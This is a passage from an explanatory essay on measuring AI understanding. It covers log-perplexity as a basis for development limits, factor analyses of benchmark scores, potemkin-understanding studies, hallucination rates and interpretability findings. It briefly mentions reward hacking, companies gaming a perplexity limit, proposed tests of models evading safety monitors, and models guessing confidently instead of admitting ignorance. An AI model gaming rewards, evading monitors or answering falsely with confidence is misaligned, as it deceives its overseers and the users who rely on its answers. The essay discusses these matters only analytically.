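Pachocki also concedes that companies are hard to compare, because they train on different data and test on different text. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The online notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity. Suppose a model's values of −ln p on a file add up to 300. If the tokenizer divides the file into 300 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00. If another tokenizer divides it into 330 tokens and the total stays at 300, the log-perplexity is 0.91. This drop of 0.09 is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though prediction has not improved.

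One other company, Microsoft, has made a direct comparison. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own evaluation set. Suleyman puts this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. PYMNTS reports him as saying that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. The two accounts are consistent, because in the full statement he calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case. For other companies he suggests bits per byte, which is the total number of bits divided by the size of the file in bytes. In the example above, it would be the same for both tokenizers.

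Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that an outside body could fairly easily make one dataset for testing every company's models, but it would still have to decide what to include. Pachocki himself left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his code results because OpenAI had trained them on data that makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability. A model trained mainly on medical journals might score poorly on code for the same reason, so a code score is a doubtful measure of what a model understands about medicine.

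Even within one company, the differences between scores are hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss). It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

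According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before February 2026, so it could distort the slow part of the curve but would not explain the sudden fall.

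Also, no model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the name of a variable. Nobody knows the floor, which is the log-perplexity that would remain for an ideal predictor. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the removable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 25% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in log-perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, equal differences in log-perplexity do not represent equal differences in ability, which is also a problem with the Epoch index.

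### Abilities that come after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. This produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Log-perplexity measures only the base model. It also doesn't capture what the model can do with intermediate steps, because the model has to give the next token a probability immediately. A model might do badly at predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" and still reach 408 reliably when it can write out the working.

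Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But GPT-4 got almost everything wrong on the school competition paper mentioned earlier, while GPT-5 got most of it right. Somebody who followed only log-perplexity from 2023 to late 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had made hardly any progress. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

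Anthropic's chief science officer provided more exact figures in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and comparing log-perplexity with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his numbers for four OpenAI models:

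| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their base models predict code almost equally well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Of the four models in the table, GPT-4.5 has the best log-perplexity but only the third-best score. This evidence is firmer than the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because all four models came after the change of tokenizer, so that change can't account for the results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

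Log-perplexity may still be useful despite the results in the table. Of the two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower log-perplexity scores ten points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

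Pachocki has a reply that would save the measure. He distinguishes creating a model's latent capabilities, which happens in pretraining, from eliciting them afterwards by prompting or further training. On this view, GPT-4o and o3 may have started with much the same potential, and OpenAI drew more of it out of o3. Whether o3 understands mathematics better than GPT-4o depends partly on what understanding is. Hills defines it by what someone can do with an explanation, so on her account a model that can't yet use what it has stored lacks something essential. Wilkenfeld's account includes both a representation and a way of using it, so it too would allow reinforcement learning to improve understanding. The two models would understand mathematics equally well only if understanding were the potential alone, and few people would say that a gifted child who hasn't yet learned algebra already understands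 it.

### A basis for limits on development?

Kaplan thinks log-perplexity alone is not good enough for deciding when to slow down, though a measure could miss part of understanding and still be good enough for that. A limit based on log-perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. It would also give companies a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Companies could also use the delay to find better ways to train models.

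Companies could also game the limit. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest choices about tokenizers or training data. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers.

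They still think companies should adopt the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and others could improve the rules later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that progress would jump when a company broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. They would strongly prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

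According to Faisal, Kaplan would use three measures: a capability score taken after all training (such as the Epoch index), direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. In September Anthropic had already published figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

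The capability score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks, and developers can't calculate it until the model is finished. They can calculate log-perplexity during pretraining, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, which is useful for deciding whether to continue. The tests of evasion and the estimate of research speed measure two of the dangers directly, but neither is meant to measure how well a model understands anything. Pachocki's proposal also refers to "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan agree that a limit should use more than one number, but they disagree about whether log-perplexity should be the main one.

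## Do models' scores on different tests reflect one capability?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and the same is true of people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the discovery of the pattern in people to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Spearman proposed that this was due to a single general intelligence, which he called g. Psychologists still argue about what g is, but they have found the pattern in many populations, and one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. The figure is often higher for AI models, but that alone doesn't show that every benchmark measures the same capability.

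### How factor analysis works

Researchers study such patterns with factor analysis, which tries to account for the correlations between many tests using a few latent variables, called factors. With one factor, the equation is:

x = λf + e

- **x** is a model's score on a test, rescaled so that the scores of all the models have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how far the scores spread around their average.)
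- **f** is the model's level of the factor. Each model has one value of f, which applies to every test. It also has a variance of 1.
- **λ** is the test's loading, or how strongly scores on that test rise with the factor.
- **e** is everything specific to the test, including luck and any skill that no other test requires. The method assumes that e is unrelated to f and to the e of every other test.

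Suppose three tests have only f in common, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and look for loadings that reproduce them. Three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly, so a good fit with three tests is little evidence that they share a single factor. Twelve tests have 66 correlations, so the evidence is much stronger if twelve loadings come close to reproducing all of them.

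The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, which average 60%, so the factor explains 60% of the total variance. "Explains" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply that the factor causes anything.

Some studies instead report a share of the common variance, which is the part that all the extracted factors account for together. Zhu's figure of 74.5% for the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is one example. Zhu extracted three factors from twelve benchmarks. The squared loadings add up to 7.79 for the largest factor, 2.34 for the second and 0.32 for the third. The largest factor therefore accounts for 7.79 of the combined 10.45, or 74.5%. But each benchmark is rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12, and the same factor accounts for only 65% of it. If Zhu had extracted one factor,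 it would have accounted for 100% of the common variance by definition.

Other studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most total variance. This sum, called the first component, accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in Zhu's data. Unlike factor analysis, principal component analysis doesn't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each one, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

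### One factor, three or eight?

Kearns describes two early studies that applied these methods to language models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into categories from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their final model had a general factor that affected every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

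Later studies have more data but still disagree about the number of factors. Kearns kept five factors for 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average person. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor across ten benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in a broader collection that included summarising documents and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

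| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | – |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | 1 general, 6 specific | – |
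| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of total variance |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules researchers use to decide how many factors to keep. Most of these rules use eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one test's variance. In Zhu's data, the first component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, so it accounts for as much variance as about nine and a half tests. The second component has an eigenvalue of 0.91.

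Kaiser's rule is to keep components with an eigenvalue above 1, because anything smaller accounts for less variance than a single test. Parallel analysis is usually stricter in small samples. Researchers generate many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding one in 95% of the random tables. For 96 models and twelve tests, the second eigenvalue would have to exceed 1.57. Both rules give Zhu one factor. A rule that required 85% of the variance would keep two, since the first two components account for 87%. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs how well a statistical model fits against how complicated it is, selects four.

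Sample size also affects how many factors parallel analysis keeps. Random tables with thousands of rows have eigenvalues close to 1, so smaller factors can pass. This is probably one reason Kearns, who used the same method as Zhu on 4,395 models, kept five factors.

Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with an 85% threshold, and they treated the eight skills as uncorrelated. Zhu argues that when tests share a strong general factor, this assumption spreads that factor's variance over several artificially independent ones. If Zhu is right, the method partly explains why Maimon and colleagues found no single dominant factor. They don't claim that eight is the one correct number, but they show that it is fairly stable, because the same factors reappeared when they left out 30% of the models at random. The factors are also useful, since Maimon and colleagues could estimate a new model's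 results on all 44 tasks from only twelve of those tasks.

The names of the factors are less reliable. Maimon and colleagues had language models suggest names based on the tasks with the highest loadings. MMLU, a knowledge test, loaded mainly on the factor named "fine-grained entailment and token bias".

The scale of the scores can also change the result. Kearns repeated the analysis after a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of a test's range. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% to 41%, and a second factor accounted for 37%. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard data, the largest factor's share rose to 91.8%.

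Hardy and colleagues avoided some of these problems by stating six possible structures in advance and comparing them on answers to individual questions. In the structure they preferred, a model's answer depends on a general factor g and a factor s for the benchmark that the question comes from:

answer = λ₁g + λ₂s + e

The researchers used held-back answers to check how often each structure gave a right answer a higher predicted score than a wrong one. This structure did so 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single factor. A structure with six unrelated factors and no general factor also reached 95%, but it reproduced the correlations between questions less well. None of the six structures was fully adequate, because all of them underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. Some of the more flexible structures fitted well even after the researchers randomly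 shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common.

### Skills that improve together

Even one dominant factor would not show that models have one capability, as the thermodynamics scores illustrated. Zhu accepts that several capabilities improving together could produce the same correlations. Take two skills, A and B:

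A = T + a
B = T + b

Suppose a model's skill at A is T + a and its skill at B is T + b. T is a trend that depends only on the model's release date, and it has a variance of 4 across all models. The terms a and b are independent of T and of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Each skill therefore has a variance of 5. The two skills share only T, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released on the same date, T is constant and the correlation is 0. A buyer comparing those models could not use their skill at A to predict their skill at B.

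With twelve such skills, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8, or 82% of the total variance, and each of the others would be 0.2, so an analyst would keep one factor. Zhu's actual figures, 9.53 and 79.4%, are almost the same.

The correlations weaken but remain when a shared trend is removed, which suggests that the trend isn't the whole explanation. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time for 19 models and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size instead of date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

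Zhu did the most careful version of this test, choosing the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The data came from a copy of the leaderboard made on July 6, 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

A curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' levels of the largest factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reports that the prediction failed. The result depends heavily on whether different settings of the same model are counted separately. With only one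 configuration of each model, which left 89, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

All three studies found that the scores remained related after the adjustment, which is evidence that benchmarks have something in common besides date or size. But it isn't strong evidence for one capability, because models released on the same day still differ in their budgets and training data. A richer developer can afford to improve twelve unrelated skills at once, so the example would work the same way if T stood for money.

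The adjustment can also remove too much. If models had one general ability that improved steadily over time, subtracting the trend would remove much of the difference between models in that ability. At the extreme, if all models of the same date had exactly the same ability, their adjusted scores would differ only by chance and would not correlate, even though every test measured that ability.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among the four newest models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. When Krakauer added models to a single analysis in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

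### When two statistical tests disagree

Zhu mainly asked whether a leaderboard needs separate columns for "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. The leaderboard had four, including one in which a model carries out a bank's procedures. Zhu tested in two ways whether these benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses.

The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks had a separate factor behind them after the adjustment for date. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor. A test of factual knowledge did too, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor. The three factors were also strongly correlated.

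In the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The table shows the average share of the variation in the left-out scores that each method accounted for, among models Zhu had not used to fit the predictions.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
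| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| Largest factor only | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |

Three factors predicted slightly better than a plain average, reducing the error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The largest factor predicted badly on its own, so a factor that accounts for most of the common variance isn't necessarily the best single number for prediction.

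The result depends on how the predictions are made. The 0.037 improvement came from a linear method, which adds up weighted scores. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by whether a score is above or below some value. With these, the plain average predicted better than the three factors on all four economic benchmarks, and by much wider margins of 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear result because the linear methods predicted better overall and 96 models are few for a tree-based method. This is reasonable, but Zhu hadn't chosen a method in advance, so the advantage of three factors is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

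If we accept the linear result, the two tests disagree because one requires a larger second dimension than the other. With 96 models, parallel analysis can distinguish a second dimension from noise only if its eigenvalue is above 1.57, but a much smaller dimension can still improve a prediction a little. So even when parallel analysis supports one factor, there may be others too small to detect in that sample.

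The predictive test doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, though. Zhu predicted each one from data that included the other three, and did not try leaving out all four at once. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so a plain average of scores seems to leave out information about most of the tests.

### Differences between models and the structure within one

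All of these analyses compare models with one another, so they can't show how abilities are organised within a single model. Newer laptops, for example, have both faster processors and more memory than older ones, so an analysis of laptops from the past twenty years would find a strong general factor. But the processor and the memory are separate parts, and either can fail while the other still works.

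Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has to the same degree. Models need to read English to answer most benchmark questions. If they all read equally well, reading ability doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores, so no factor will represent it.

Krakauer makes a related distinction between g as a statistical summary of the correlations between tests and g as a real cause of them, such as a single mental capacity that people use in every test. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations could arise without a single capacity if tests drew on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities that vary equally, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test requires. If one test requires abilities 1 to 80 and another requires abilities 21 to 100, they share 60, and their scores have a correlation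 of 60/80, or 0.75, even though no general ability is involved.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, hypothesise that language models' performance on very different benchmarks depends mainly on one skill, predicting internet text. However, the models share much of their training data, which could improve many separate skills at once.

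Krakauer looked for evidence of a real cause by removing the first component and checking which correlations remained. Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were scores in coding and school arithmetic, while the average of all the remaining correlations was −0.24. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average is not a sign of a trade-off between skills. The two positive correlations are more interesting, but the one between mathematics and science almost disappeared in models released after March 2024.

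Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same uncertainty in terms of two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

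Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its capabilities index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. The second is only borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models score highly on the second component if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively bad at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called this dimension "Claudiness".

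The pattern is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues found another sign that one skill can improve without others improving. Models trained to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but tended to do worse on the factor specific to a benchmark of informal reasoning. Only the gain was very consistent across their analyses. Both findings come from comparing different models, which may also differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to train one model further on a single skill and measure the effect on its other skills.

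### Is a general factor still useful?

A general factor can help predict performance even if it isn't a single capability. Human g predicts school results and performance at work, although psychologists disagree about its cause. Similarly, a company can use a model's average on other tests to predict how it will do on an economic benchmark. That average accounted for 77% of the variation in Zhu's data.

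Such predictions are safest for tests that resemble those included in the average. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to study human thinking. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. With ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only a reason to check unusual tasks separately.

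A score can also predict results well across all models but less well among current ones, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. In the example of skills A and B, the correlation of 0.8 came entirely from the difference between old and new models. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but the top of a ranking can still be unreliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their models by the general factor, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time and publishing their scores on each benchmark as well as the overall index.

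## Can a model have one form of understanding of a subject and lack another?

Some researchers study how a single model's abilities fit together by giving it several tasks that depend on the same concept and checking whether it succeeds at one and fails at another. Others trace the calculations inside the model.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when Mancoridis and colleagues had it complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When they then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

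A person who knew all this would be very unlikely to write that line. Mancoridis and colleagues build a theory of testing around such cases. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels a piece of text 1 if it is valid for the concept and 0 if it isn't. For the concept of a haiku, the texts include definitions as well as poems. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of texts, S, that meets this condition:

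if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who judges the keystone correctly has the whole concept right. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get both the definition and their own poems wrong, so an examiner who asks for the definition will find the mistake.

A keystone is a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand a concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept. (The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.) An exam made up of keystones is a valid test for models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

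To test this, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept as valid or invalid, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example to make it valid or invalid.

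The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers. A model guessing at random would get half of the classifications wrong, and the researchers wanted a rate of 1 to mean "no better than chance". The models therefore misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each domain without the doubling, averaged across the seven models.

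| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generate | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Edit | 34% | 42% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classification and the hardest for generation, while psychological biases showed the reverse pattern. So even using a concept doesn't seem to be a single ability in these models.

The tasks may account for some of this. One game theory task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, often with no number appearing twice. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A model could understand this and still make a mistake filling in the table. For the biases, the right answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.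 Experts can reasonably disagree about such posts.

Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. They argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this only with examples. The comparison matters because students can also recite definitions that they can't apply, like the boy who could repeat why his house burned down. The researchers partly address this in a further analysis, where they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. That would normally be enough to convince us that a human student understood the concept, but models that met this standard did only modestly better on ten further questions.

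The second procedure needs no human graders:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU correctly.
2. It writes five related questions that test the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
3. In a separate query, the same model grades the answers.

If the model rejects its own answer or approves the altered one, that counts as a potemkin. In one example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it.

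The potemkin rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31% of the verdicts were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because the procedure would miss cases where a model approved its own wrong answer. But the rate is a lower bound only if every unexpected verdict reflects a misunderstanding, and some may come from badly worded questions or careless errors in long calculations.

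A simpler test measured only consistency. Nine models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, wrote valid and invalid examples of the 32 concepts and later classified their own examples. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases and o3-mini in less than 2%. The researchers conclude that the models' failures reflect conflicting ideas of the same concept as well as wrong ones. That is plausible for GPT-4o but less so for DeepSeek-R1, which was inconsistent in only about 2% of cases and still failed just over half of the editing tasks. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study's rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

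### Knowing facts and recognising ignorance

More recent models show a different gap. AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, measures both how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it with the argument that ordinary grading encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

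hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong therefore has a rate of 100%, while one that answers ten correctly and declines the other 90 has a rate of 0%.

The rates of the leading models in autumn 2026 differed widely. Artificial Analysis' November report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its October report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

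The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the net score is a − h(1 − a), so any two of the three figures determine the third. This gives the following results per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
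|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but also the most wrong ones. Carbon had the best net score even though it gave the fewest correct answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who checks every answer anyway might want Fable 5.1, while a doctor with no time to check would probably want Carbon. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis counts accuracy twice as heavily as hallucination rate, so a model can offset a loss of one percentage point in accuracy by lowering its hallucination rate by two.

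Developers have also changed one of these abilities without changing the other. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on an earlier version of the test, at 53%. It was clearly more accurate than its predecessor, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the same hallucination rate, 88%, for both. In 2026, OpenAI reduced its hallucination rate without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are better evidence of separate abilities than a weak correlation across many models would be, because each is between a model and its direct predecessor.

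It is less clear that the rate measures whether a model recognises its own ignorance. A model might be confidently wrong because its training text contained a false statement. Or it might have some internal sign that it doesn't know the answer but give one anyway, because its training rewarded attempts. The second explanation is realistic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) mentions research suggesting that models internally represent how confident they are in what they know about a person or thing. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

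### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz, who also wrote the paper on the three camps in the debate about AI understanding, distinguish three tiers of understanding. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network reaches its output. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz base the tiers on what researchers have found in this space.

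The first tier is conceptual understanding. A model has it when one direction in the space, called a feature, represents the same thing however the text describes it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge itself was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

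The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, requires a model to connect its features in ways that match facts about the world. For example, a model that has linked its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball can complete "Michael Jordan plays" correctly.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. When they asked which other symptom to check for, its top answer was "visual disturbances". A doctor would ask about the same symptom, because the others suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But the model could have given that answer just because the words often appear near the other symptoms in medical texts.

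The researchers checked by tracing which features activated which. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits its second diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This is good evidence that the diagnosis helped produce the answer. However, the evidence comes from a single prompt, and the connections are specific to one disease, so a model could have them for preeclampsia but not for diabetes.

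The third tier is principled understanding, in which a general procedure replaces many memorised facts. Researchers call the parts of a model that carry out this procedure a circuit. The best-known example comes from a small network that learned modular addition, which starts again from zero after a fixed number, as a clock does. At first the network seemed to have only memorised its training examples. A researcher left it training over a holiday and returned to find that it could solve new problems. It had replaced its memorised examples with a compact method, much like replacing the multiplication table discussed earlier with the multiplication rule.

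Larger models have such circuits too. Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is eight months after June?" by converting June to 6, adding 8 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. It does the addition with 28 neurons in one layer, and it uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with weekdays and hours. If that circuit keeps working, a correct answer about months is some evidence that the model can answer similar questions about weekdays. The connections behind the preeclampsia answer don't support a similar conclusion about other diseases.

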